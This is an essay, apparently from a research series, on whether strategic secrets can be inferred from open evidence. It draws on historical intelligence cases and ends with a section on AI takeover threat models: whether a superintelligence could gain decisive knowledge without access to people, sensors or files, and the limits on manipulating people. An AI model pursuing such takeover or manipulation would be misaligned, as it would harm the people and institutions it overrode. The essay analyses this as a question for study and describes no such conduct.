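Obama approved the raid on 29 April. Troops reached the house at half past midnight on 2 May, local time, and killed bin Laden within nine minutes. Several independent methods then confirmed his identity. The raid thus also provided the intelligence that settled whether he was in the house.

Letters from the house also revealed that the courier and his brother were exhausted after hiding bin Laden for eight years, and that he had agreed to move elsewhere by September 2011, according to CIA's *Minutes and Hours* (2022). Nobody in Washington had known this, and if Obama had waited a few more months for proof, the Americans might have lost bin Laden.

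### What a better reasoner could have skipped

The search took almost ten years, and the analysts were slow at times. Whether a much better reasoner could have found the house with less collected intelligence depends on which steps in the search reasoning could have replaced.

| Link | How the CIA established it | Could better reasoning have replaced the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden relied on couriers | Analysis, confirmed by reports | Largely |
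| One associate was called al-Kuwaiti | Collection | No |
| He mattered more than the others | Collection, then analysis | No, but it needed less evidence than the CIA waited for |
| His real name | Collection, then analysis | No |
| His voice on a new phone | Collection, then analysis | No |
| The house he lived in | Collection | No |
| Bin Laden was probably there | Analysis of new observations | No, and it could not produce certainty |
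| Bin Laden was there | Collection, by the raid | No |

Analysts decided whom to look for and where to look next, but each new fact came from intelligence collection. The theory about couriers gave them a reason to single out al-Kuwaiti's phone from thousands of others, and they needed the intercepts to identify the person the theory described.

A better reasoner could have saved time midway through the search. CIA headquarters asked interrogators in June 2002 to question Abu Zubaydah about al-Kuwaiti, but they did not until July 2003. Five years passed between the first reports of al-Kuwaiti's closeness to bin Laden and the study that dismissed the other captives' denials. Someone who could read the whole file at once might have made al-Kuwaiti the main target by early 2004.

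But nobody could have reasoned from Ghul's description to an address. Suppose Pakistan had 20 million homes and only one in 100,000 was as secretive as the house in Abbottabad. That would still leave 200 candidates, and the CIA would first have had to find out which households burned their rubbish and kept their children at home. These details became persuasive because the courier had already led the CIA to one particular house. Someone with Pakistan's telephone records and detailed pictures of every town might have found it another way, but that would have required more access than the CIA had.

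No reasoning in January 2004 could have produced the address, because the house did not yet exist. Bin Laden moved there in 2005, after hiding in several other places. Faster analysis could therefore have led to the discovery at most about five years earlier, and only if the Americans had also detected al-Kuwaiti's new phone sooner.

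## Secrets correctly inferred without spies

The Allied estimate of German tank production in the Second World War is the best counterexample to the idea that people learn contingent facts only through access. German leaders could have chosen to build twice as many tanks, so the number was as contingent as any secret in this field. A few analysts with lists of serial numbers estimated it far more accurately than Allied intelligence had from agents and prisoners. Their problem was easier than the CIA's search for one house in Pakistan, because every captured tank was evidence about the rest, while studying other houses could not give the CIA the address.

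### German tank production

Early in the war the Allies estimated German arms production by projecting prewar figures forward or by working out what the German army would need. Agents and prisoners also supplied many reports on individual factories. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recalled that these reports contradicted each other so thoroughly that an analyst could find support for any output figure. Analysts therefore relied on whatever seemed reasonable.

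In early 1943 a section of the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment, starting with tyres. Manufacturers numbered their products to trace faults and supply the right spare parts.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total, N, and the enemy captures k of them at random. If the highest number among them is m, the factory has made at least m tanks. It has probably made more, because capturing the very last one would be a coincidence. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, a 2026 paper, uses the gaps between the captured numbers to estimate how many more. Below m there are m − k numbers that nobody has seen, and they lie in k gaps, one beneath each captured number. The average gap is therefore (m − k)/k, which equals m/k − 1. In a random sample the stretch above m should on average be as long as the other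 gaps, so the best estimate adds one average gap to the highest number:

estimated N = m + m/k − 1

If the enemy captures five tanks and the highest serial number is 60, the 55 unseen numbers below it fall into five gaps that average 11. Adding one more average gap to 60 gives an estimate of 71 tanks.

*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the same formula more rigorously. If a factory has made N tanks and k are captured at random, the highest captured number averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1) over many samples, and putting that average into the formula gives exactly N. A single estimate can still be well off. If the factory had made 107 tanks, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all five captured numbers were 60 or lower. With 20 captured tanks, the chance that all their numbers were 60 or lower would be about 5 per cent if the factory had made 68.

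German tanks were harder to count from their chassis numbers, because each new model's numbers started at a new hundred, leaving the end of the previous hundred unused. Analysts noticed that 37 per cent of the chassis numbers they had for one type fell in the first quarter of a hundred and only 18 per cent in the last quarter. From this they estimated how many numbers the factories had skipped. They later found that gearboxes were numbered in unbroken series, which made the job much easier.

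Shortly before the Normandy landings, Allied commanders heard rumours that Germany was making large numbers of a new tank, the Panther. Allied analysts had two captured Panthers, each with 48 rubber wheel tyres, and every tyre carried the number of its mould. For one manufacturer, the highest mould number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that it had 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. From this, the analysts calculated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records later showed that the figure was 276.

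Ruggles and Brodie compared three of their monthly figures for all tanks with the Allied intelligence estimates and the German records:

| Month | German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the intelligence agencies. Their figures come from a document of August 1942, while the embassy's analysts worked out past production later, with more captured material. But the agencies still accepted a figure of about 18,000 tanks for 1942 when the first tank report appeared, although the serial numbers indicated 3,400.

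The method failed when its assumptions were wrong. It underestimated assault gun production in 1942 by 71 per cent because the men collecting markings neglected assault guns in favour of tanks. For June and July 1944, it produced an estimate of 18,000 V-1 flying bombs, but Germany had probably completed no more than 6,000. The analysts had counted components, and a shortage of sheet metal was delaying the finished bombs.

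The analysts also needed a good deal of collected evidence. Their first tank report used about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured papers such as log books and repair records. The Allies used this sample to estimate the total statistically. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) lists secret sources and prisoners among the conventional methods that had proved unreliable, so in this case a small amount of hard evidence was more useful than many human reports.

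Analysis most clearly influenced the decision about whether to bomb ammunition factories. Prisoners had spoken of shortages, which would have made the factories a good target. But the dates stamped on captured shells showed that most types had been in storage for a long time, so the planners left the ammunition industry off their target list.

### Clues in newspapers, journals and share prices

Berthold Jacob, a German journalist in exile, wrote about his country's secret rearmament. In March 1935 German agents lured him to Switzerland and kidnapped him, and Germany returned him six months later after Swiss protests. In a much-repeated story, he told his interrogators that everything he had published about the army's units and commanders came from German newspapers, including wedding and funeral notices naming officers and their regiments. The method is plausible, because a growing army cannot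 easily keep its officers out of the local press. But the story has probably been embellished. The book in which Jacob listed the commanders seems to have appeared in 1936, after his release, and a journalist trying to protect informants would also have credited the newspapers.

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942, while serving in the army, he looked for new foreign papers on fission and found that they had stopped appearing. According to Linda Hall Library, a science library in the United States, he concluded that the Germans, the British and the Americans must all be working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov and to the official in charge of science at the State Defence Committee.

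The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work, as The New York Review of Books notes. Physicists elsewhere might have stopped publishing for the same reason, but this explanation was weaker for American journals because the papers disappeared at the end of 1940, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, a year before the United States entered the war. Flerov was right about all three countries, although the German project never came close to a bomb. He could infer from the missing papers that governments were keeping the subject secret, but not how far they had got.

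When Flerov wrote his letter, Moscow had already held the British report on the feasibility of a bomb for six months, so a spy had supplied more than he could infer. The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference, and the Wilson Center credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small programme.

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the Americans were using in their new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues refused to tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. As he remembered it, the Lithium Corporation of America rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. In January he circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it.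 On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb fuelled with lithium.

The memorandum is lost, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, took the share prices from old newspapers. The shares had fallen to $3.50 in September 1953 and ended the year at just over $5. They did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test. If Alchian wrote it in January, he had seen a much smaller rise than he remembered.

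In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether the rise in late 1953 was large enough to be meaningful. The company's returns from mid-November to mid-December were unusually high compared with the first seven months of the year. The result weakens if the comparison period ends a month earlier, and if that period also includes most of 1954, the returns look ordinary until the end of March. Alchian had only a handful of candidates, so a blind guess would have had perhaps one chance in four of being right. A careful reader might have guessed lithium without the prices, because *Popular Science* had suggested in September 1952 that it might be "the H Bomb metal".

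It is also unclear whether the inference was independent of secret sources. Alchian had none, but the share price may have risen because other investors had them. The company announced on 30 November that revenue per share had grown eightfold in a year, and Struby thinks people who knew this may have bought shares beforehand. Newhard also suspects that inside information played a part.

### The Nth Country Experiment

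In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set up the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive has published what the government has released about the project.

The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but not classified material. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have revealed whether an idea was right.

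The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The participants, who worked part-time, took three and presented their final design in the spring of 1967. They then gave a long series of briefings to government agencies before James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

This is strong evidence that intelligent people can rediscover a technical secret. The physicists had advantages over the wartime designers at Los Alamos, though, since they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later publications on related science. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the biggest obstacle to turning a design into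 a weapon, as it was for the Soviet Union in 1945.

### How the first Soviet test was detected

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and that mid-1950 was only remotely possible. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the agency had almost no direct evidence from inside the Soviet programme. Its analysts reasoned from prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, and from the time the American project had taken. In 1946 they had forecast a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and this forecast became "more precise but less accurate" as they refined it.

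They also had a human source who could have corrected them. From December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, a material used in producing uranium metal. By January the works was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the figures. The analysts calculated that so much calcium implied far more uranium than they believed the Soviet Union had. They concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly, rather than question the geological estimate.

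On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactive traces on its air filters. Burr (2009), in an introduction to the declassified records, calls this the 112th alert of the American detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so an alert alone was weak evidence of a nuclear test.

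Further evidence was much harder to explain away. More aircraft collected samples, British crews found the debris north of Scotland, and the US Navy found it in rainwater. Separate laboratories identified products of nuclear fission, used their state of decay to estimate when the explosion had happened, and established that the bomb had used plutonium.

On 9 September the CIA's director sent Truman a report of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, which the National Security Archive later published. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the agency's analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Truman announced the explosion three days later. According to the History News Network, Soviet leaders had not known that the Americans could detect it.

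Reasoning from debris succeeded where reasoning from geology had failed, because the debris could hardly have come from anything but an atomic explosion. But it depended on detection flights to collect the debris. These had become routine only that spring, and officials who trusted the forecast could easily have put them off for another year. The next regular British flight was not due until 14 September, by which time important evidence might have been lost.

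### What made these secrets inferable

A bomb design obeys the same physical laws everywhere, so the Livermore physicists could check their ideas by calculation. Physics could not show how many tanks Germany had built, but there were thousands of them and the factories numbered them in order, so analysts could estimate the total from a sample. The Soviet test was a single event whose date no one could have calculated, but a bomb exploded in the open air scatters debris across borders, and the Soviets could not prevent that.

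Other traces remain because removing them would cause problems. After 1940, Germany tried to hide who made its tanks by replacing the manufacturers' names with codes, but it kept the serial numbers because it needed them for repairs. One Krupp factory filed its name off the old nameplate and stamped the code on it. A government can also reveal a secret by trying to hide it, as the Americans and British did when their physicists stopped publishing.

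Each inference still needed observations, and left other secrets untouched:

| Secret | What the inference needed | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| German tank production | Captured documents and vehicles | Where the tanks would fight |
| German army commanders | Local newspapers | Their orders |
| Western bomb projects | Foreign physics journals | Their size, methods and progress |
| The hydrogen bomb's metal | Company records and share prices | How the bomb worked |
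| A workable bomb design | Published science | Who was building one |
| The first Soviet test | Samples of air and rain | How many bombs would follow |

The secrets in the right-hand column mostly concern a particular choice or place. An order to attack on a certain morning, for example, is given once, can't be deduced from physical laws and may leave no trace outside a few offices. The dispute over whether fallout revealed the design of the hydrogen bomb showed that even a physical trace may not answer every question.

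These successes are also a biased sample. People retell the story of Alchian because he was right, and would have forgotten his memorandum if he had picked beryllium. Suppose 40 analysts each draw a bold conclusion from thin evidence, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. About four will succeed, and a collection of those four stories would make the method look reliable. John McCone's correct guess about the missiles in Cuba is subject to the same bias.

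This objection applies least to the work on serial numbers, because its practitioners made many estimates and published their failures too. Ruggles and Brodie compared estimates for seven kinds of equipment with German records and judged that more than 90 per cent were close enough to be useful. They were assessing their own method, but they gave the figures. The detection system's record, including its 111 false alerts, is also known. Judging Flerov and Alchian in the same way would require knowing how often a subject disappears from the journals without a secret project behind it, and how often a small mining company's shares rise by nearly half for ordinary reasons.

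## How often access to a secret decided the outcome

Stories about spies are as selective as stories about clever analysts. Historians write about Richard Sorge and Oleg Penkovsky because they reported something important, and few readers would want a biography of an agent who didn't. A list of famous cases therefore cannot show how often access to a secret decides the outcome. Measuring that would require a count that includes the failures. Researchers have come closest to such a count in a different field, the detection of terrorist plots in the United States.

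### How American terrorist plots came to light

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Plotters carried out 18 of them, and the other 68 were foiled. The study used press reports, court papers and government publications to record who supplied the first clue to each foiled plot. Police and federal investigators supplied it in 35 cases, members of the public in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13 (19 per cent).

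Access to a secret mattered in more than 19 per cent of the plots, because a plotter's friend who calls the police has access too. In 29 of the 68 cases the first clue was a report of the specific plot, usually because a member of the public came forward or the plotters tried to recruit someone who was secretly working for the authorities. "Connecting the dots", or finding links between scattered records, triggered a full investigation in only three cases. Police discovered another six plots by luck during routine work such as a traffic stop.

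Strom and colleagues warn that their public sources probably miss plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret, and that they have too few cases for proper statistics. They also left out, for sensible reasons, more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which anyone had prevented. Including them would cut the share of plots stopped from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent.

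Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, used a larger sample of 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad since 1987. Some plotters bungled the attack or gave up, and in 24 cases the reason for failure was unclear. Outsiders stopped the remaining 128, sometimes by more than one method:

| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the United States (89) | Plots abroad (39) |
|---|---|---|
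| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations overseas | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, e-mails and online activity | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of prisoners | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or border officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made themselves | 5 | 0 |

Dahl concluded that precise information about particular plots stops attacks, and that imaginative analysis seldom does. One of his examples is a group of men who planned to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 they asked a shop to copy a video of their weapons training onto a DVD. An employee watched it and told the police, and the FBI then placed two informants in the group.

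Dahl acknowledges that because he looked only at plots that failed, he could not tell whether informants were just as common around attacks that succeeded. Some of his cases may not have been plots. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, but investigators found no firm evidence that they meant to attack anything.

Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a sample that included successful attacks. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, summarises 121 plots since 1993. Only 15 succeeded completely, and outside intervention wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent. Surveillance was the main reason in 36 per cent of the foiled cases, informants in 29 per cent, and tips from the community or family in 17 per cent. But the brief gives these figures only for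 foiled plots, so it still does not show how often an attack went ahead despite the presence of an informant.

People who plotted entirely alone accounted for only 14 per cent of plots in the brief, but 63 per cent of the definite or possible loners had some success. We would expect this if most plots fail because somebody else knows about them. The evidence is weak, though, because loners may also choose simpler attacks, and armed assaults succeeded more often than bombings in the same data.

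In 12 cases the authorities learned of the plan when the plotter first talked about it, then let it run to the last moment. In most of these, undercover officers had supplied a fake bomb or disabled weapons. Some of these plotters might never have got beyond talking without the officers, so not every case should be counted as an attack that access prevented.

### Telephone records and the claim of 50 foiled plots

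In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what the callers said. President Obama answered that the NSA's programmes had averted at least 50 threats, and the agency's director, Keith Alexander, gave Congress a similar figure.

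*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a 2014 report from the Washington research institute New America, tested these claims against the cases of 225 people charged with terrorism since the September 11 attacks. Researchers tried to establish what had started each investigation. In most cases it was an informant, a local tip or targeted intelligence work. The NSA's bulk telephone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four people. Its surveillance of foreigners abroad played a part in another 4.4 per cent.

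The government's own examples also proved weaker when examined. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Mass Surveillance Has No Record of Thwarting Large Terror Attacks* (2015), the NSA disclosed only one case in which the telephone records had been central. A San Diego man had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. According to New America, the FBI waited two months to tap his phone after the NSA linked his number to Somalia.

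The New America report has serious limits, and a critic at Lawfare, a website on national security law, called it "fatally flawed". The researchers could not find out what had started the investigation for 62 people, or 28 per cent, far more than the share they credited to the NSA. A study of people charged in American courts will also miss plots that the agency helped to break up abroad. The finding about telephone records is still fairly safe, because officials under pressure to defend the programme had strong reason to produce better examples and did not.

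Dahl and New America use similar evidence, but Dahl thinks the authorities need more collection at ground level, while New America thinks they fail to understand and share what they already have. The lesson depends partly on whether one looks at foiled plots or successful attacks. Strom and colleagues found that in seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead, the authorities had held a clue beforehand or already had the attacker under investigation or supervision. The study found no such clue for the other 11. Even the seven are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar clues were false alarms.

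### What the newest figures leave out

More recent datasets are much larger but less useful for this question. *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States* (Kane, 2026) describes 2,976 attacks and plots from 2023 to 2025, including school shootings and planned hate crimes as well as terrorism. According to a summary by the trade publication HSToday, 42.3 per cent were foiled, often because relatives or other community members had told the police.

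Nobody can calculate from the coded data how often access to a secret decided the outcome. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) lists 62 variables, but none for how a foiled plot was discovered, so a plot reported by a mother gets the same code as one uncovered by an undercover officer. In *Written Testimony of William Braniff*, Braniff (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the government had cancelled the project's funding in March 2025. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) separately counted 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, but its coding does not cover detection either.

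A RAND study of public mass attacks collected 640 plots from 1995 to 2020. RAND's Doug Irving reports that more than half failed, two-thirds of those because of a tip from the public.

All these studies concern small groups of amateurs living among people who might report them to the police. A general staff planning an invasion can vet its clerks, and an outsider who notices something odd usually cannot report it to a police force. The studies therefore support the view that people with access expose hidden plans, but their percentages do not apply to governments.

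### East Germany's stolen technology

Economists have measured the value of industrial secrets more directly. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files when the country collapsed, but a database listing the reports it had received survived. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the entries from 1970 to 1989 to measure how much information informants had delivered on each industry.

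They compared these deliveries with the gap in total factor productivity between West and East Germany. Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so better technology raises it. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more whenever an industry had recently received more stolen information relative to its size.

Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without East German spying, the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points wider by the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, which was larger in industries already close to the West German level. An industry that is far behind may lack the machines or skills to use a stolen design, much as the Soviet Union could not use a plutonium bomb design before it had plutonium.

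Glitz and Meyersson also found evidence that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research. Copying was cheaper and safer for a manager than inventing, but a country cannot overtake another by copying alone. East Germany remained well behind despite one of the most successful spying efforts of the century.

The study gives a more credible estimate of an effect than the plot studies do, because it includes useless reports as well as useful ones. Its main weakness is that the state may have sent spies after technology for the same industries it was favouring in other ways. The study tries to allow for this, but the informants were not assigned at random. Productivity figures from a planned economy are also unreliable. Other engineers can rediscover most industrial secrets, so the result is little help in estimating the value of a secret such as the date of an attack.

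### Whether intelligence decides wars

The military historian John Keegan doubted that intelligence of any kind often decides a campaign. In *Intelligence in War* (2003), he examined cases from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet in 1798 to the late twentieth century and concluded that fighting strength usually mattered more. His best example is Crete in 1941, which the Germans took even though the British commander, Bernard Freyberg, had learned a great deal about their airborne attack from decrypted messages. Historians still argue about whether Freyberg misread the decrypts or felt unable to act on them for fear of exposing the source.

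David Kahn reached a similar view, and his scepticism is more persuasive because he spent his career writing about codebreaking. In *An Historical Theory of Intelligence* (2001) he argued that intelligence is secondary in war because it only helps a commander use his forces more efficiently. He also thought it essential to defence but not to attack, because the attacker can choose the place and time, and a defender who does not know them has to guard everywhere.

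Keegan may have set too high a standard by asking whether intelligence was enough to win, which it almost never is. A secret can be decisive, in the sense used here, even if much else was also necessary. At Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers discovered which island the Japanese navy would attack, and Admiral Chester Nimitz placed his carriers to meet it. Luck then helped the American dive bombers find their targets, as Keegan said, but without the decrypts the carriers would probably have been somewhere else.

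Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that reading German ciphers had shortened the war by at least two years. He had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, so he was judging his own colleagues' work. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the atomic bomb, which the United States had ready by August 1945 and might have used if Germany had still been fighting.

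None of these accounts shows how often a secret decided the outcome. Keegan chose a handful of campaigns, and another historian could choose different ones and reach the opposite conclusion. Kahn's distinction between attackers and defenders is more useful because it suggests where to look for decisive secrets. Many of the strongest cases, including the Israeli call-up on the morning of 6 October 1973, involve a defender who learned where or when an attack would come.

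### The claim that 80 per cent comes from open sources

People who write about intelligence often say that 80 or 90 per cent of it comes from open sources. Allen Dulles, a wartime spymaster who later ran the CIA, made an early version of this claim in 1947, while Congress was debating whether to create the agency. He told a Senate committee that open and normal means could supply over 80 per cent of the information needed to guide national policy. He presented this as his own estimate and did not base it on a count. The share also varies widely with the question, as Joseph Nye's guesses about North Korea and the environment suggested.

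Even an accurate figure would not show where the decisive facts come from. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, 950 from open sources and 50 from secret ones. If one in 1,000 open reports and one in ten secret reports changes a decision, the open reports will change about one decision and the secret reports about five. Secret sources would then supply 5 per cent of all reports but about 84 per cent of the decisive ones. At other rates, that 5 per cent could include no decisive reports. This is a practical problem. In the East German study, a small part of a huge volume of reports produced most of the gain.

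### Why the surviving record misleads

Intelligence services announce successes when they need public support, as the NSA did in 2013. After a series of arrests in December 2025, FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau had foiled four attacks that month and credited its "covert platforms", according to Fox News. Yet intelligence officers complain that they cannot reveal most of their successes, while their failures become public. Dahl quotes Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, making this point. Both can be true, because a service may announce that it stopped an attack but hide how it did so, and researchers need to know how.

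Ordinary failures are the least visible. A disaster such as Curveball leads to an official inquiry, but nobody has a reason to release the file of an agent whose reports were merely dull.

The public record also distorts comparisons between human and technical sources, because technical successes tend to stay secret longer than the work of captured agents. The Soviet Union tried Penkovsky publicly in 1963, while the United States kept the Corona satellites secret until 1995. Once the enemy has caught an agent, there is less left to protect, but a method of photography or codebreaking may still work against someone else. Britain hid its wartime codebreaking until the 1970s, so for nearly thirty years historians had to explain Allied victories without it and may have credited spies and generals with some of what it achieved. The Birds' review of Warsaw Pact documents also left out signals intelligence.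 Agents who were never caught can also be underrepresented, since a service may protect their names indefinitely.

Historians tend to write about agents who were important, and this bias is harder to correct than the gaps left by secrecy, because opening more files on the same agents does not remove it. Suppose 1,000 agents worked during the Cold War and ten of them delivered a decisive secret. If historians wrote about those ten and ten others, half the agents in the history books would have delivered a decisive secret, compared with 1 per cent of all agents.

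### What a sound count would need

Nobody has taken a representative set of government decisions and counted how often a strategic secret changed the outcome.

To estimate how often a secret decided the outcome, researchers would have to start from decisions rather than spies. They might take every international crisis that one government faced over 20 years, including those in which its intelligence was useless or it had none. For each crisis, they would need the government's estimates from before the secret arrived and every report it received, true or false, from any channel. They would then judge whether each secret changed the outcome, hastened it or only confirmed what ministers already believed. Ideally, several people would make these judgements separately, without knowing how the crisis ended.

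Such a study would also have to be fairly large. If secrets proved decisive in ten out of 100 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 17 per cent. The study would need complete files from at least one major intelligence service, and no major service has opened its files in full. Researchers would also have to record separately the cases in which leaders had the secret and ignored it, which Richard Betts considered the more harmful kind of failure, or the study would miss them.

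## What channels an AI would need

An AI system could read every surviving file on Operation Barbarossa in an afternoon, but it couldn't find the date of a new attack in any archive if a general had chosen it this morning and told six people. It would have to get the date from one of the six, from something they had written, or from visible effects of their preparations. This is a problem for the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, could defeat everyone else by thinking alone.

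The argument has four premises:

1. Success in some conflicts depends on contingent facts, such as which of forty sheds holds the missiles.
2. The data an AI already has do not settle those facts.
3. The AI can learn them only through access to new evidence, by way of people, machines or sensors.
4. Such access is limited, guarded or slow.

Greater intelligence alone therefore does not give an AI decisive knowledge.

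The conclusion follows from the first three premises. The fourth determines how much the conclusion matters, because a lack of knowledge would hardly limit an AI that could open any file and question anyone. The fourth is also the most likely to change, since it depends on how well people guard their secrets.

### Who makes the argument

Timothy B. Lee, an American journalist, argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that chess has misled people about AI. Both chess players see the whole board, so a program with more computing power can always play better. Outside chess, much of the knowledge that matters is "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations. Armies and arms manufacturers, for example, know how to make weapons and are unlikely to tell a rogue AI. Lee borrows from the economist Friedrich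 Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among people on the spot.

Most of Lee's examples are of expertise, such as how to design a rocket. Others can rediscover expertise, as Soviet physicists did with much of the atomic bomb, so his argument is stronger for an attack date or a hiding place than for the cases he chose. A reader also objected that AI programs already beat almost all human players at StarCraft, a computer war game in which each side sees only part of the map. This is good evidence that a program can reason about hidden facts, but the program, like a human player, still has to send units to look.

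Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a more formal version, as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had suggested that an AI able to improve itself might become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, according to this formula:

rate of increase in intelligence = effort put into improvement / resistance to improvement

If the effort grows with the AI's intelligence and the resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion.

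Benthall considers an agent that makes predictions by Bayes' rule. It could improve them by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior probabilities, or obtaining better data. It cannot be more accurate than a perfect calculation or faster than its hardware allows. The prior comes before any data, so the agent has no intelligent way to improve it by itself. Only better data has no upper limit, and the agent has to interact with the world to get it.

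This supports the premise that learning requires access, but Benthall lists the difficulty of obtaining data as "unknown" because it depends on the agent's surroundings. The difficulty would be very different for a program sealed in a laboratory than for one with an internet connection. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can store and use data.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, bases its argument on chaos rather than secrecy. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold each time it hits a disk, so a player who measured its starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more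 collisions.

Chaos might prevent anyone from predicting a mystery, such as what a president will decide next month, but it does nothing to hide a secret, such as an order the president signed yesterday. It could still affect spying indirectly. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder for an AI to manipulate.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Institutions cause these delays, which would exist even if nobody kept anything secret.

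### How much existing data could reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thinks people greatly underestimate what a better mind could extract from the same evidence. In *That Alien Message* (Read the Sequences), he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved.

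Decisive secrets are small when measured in bits. Identifying one of forty equally likely sheds takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Identifying the hour of an attack in the coming year takes about 13 bits, and identifying one house among 20 million takes about 24, which is still less than a short e-mail contains.

Yudkowsky adds that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation, and this condition matters more here than the limit does. If a commander picks the shed by rolling dice and nobody outside the base can see the result, a billion documents written the week before contain none of the 5.3 bits. If a driver then complains online about a muddy road to the northern sheds, some of those bits have leaked. The amount of data an AI holds is therefore a poor guide to what it could work out.

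In response to the falling-apple example, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that no webcam could detect the attraction between two apples, because a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. More frames would not help much, because the two-thousandth adds almost nothing to the ones before it. To measure the force between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with a heavy ball and a cage to keep out the wind. But titotal concedes that no real AI would have so little to work with.

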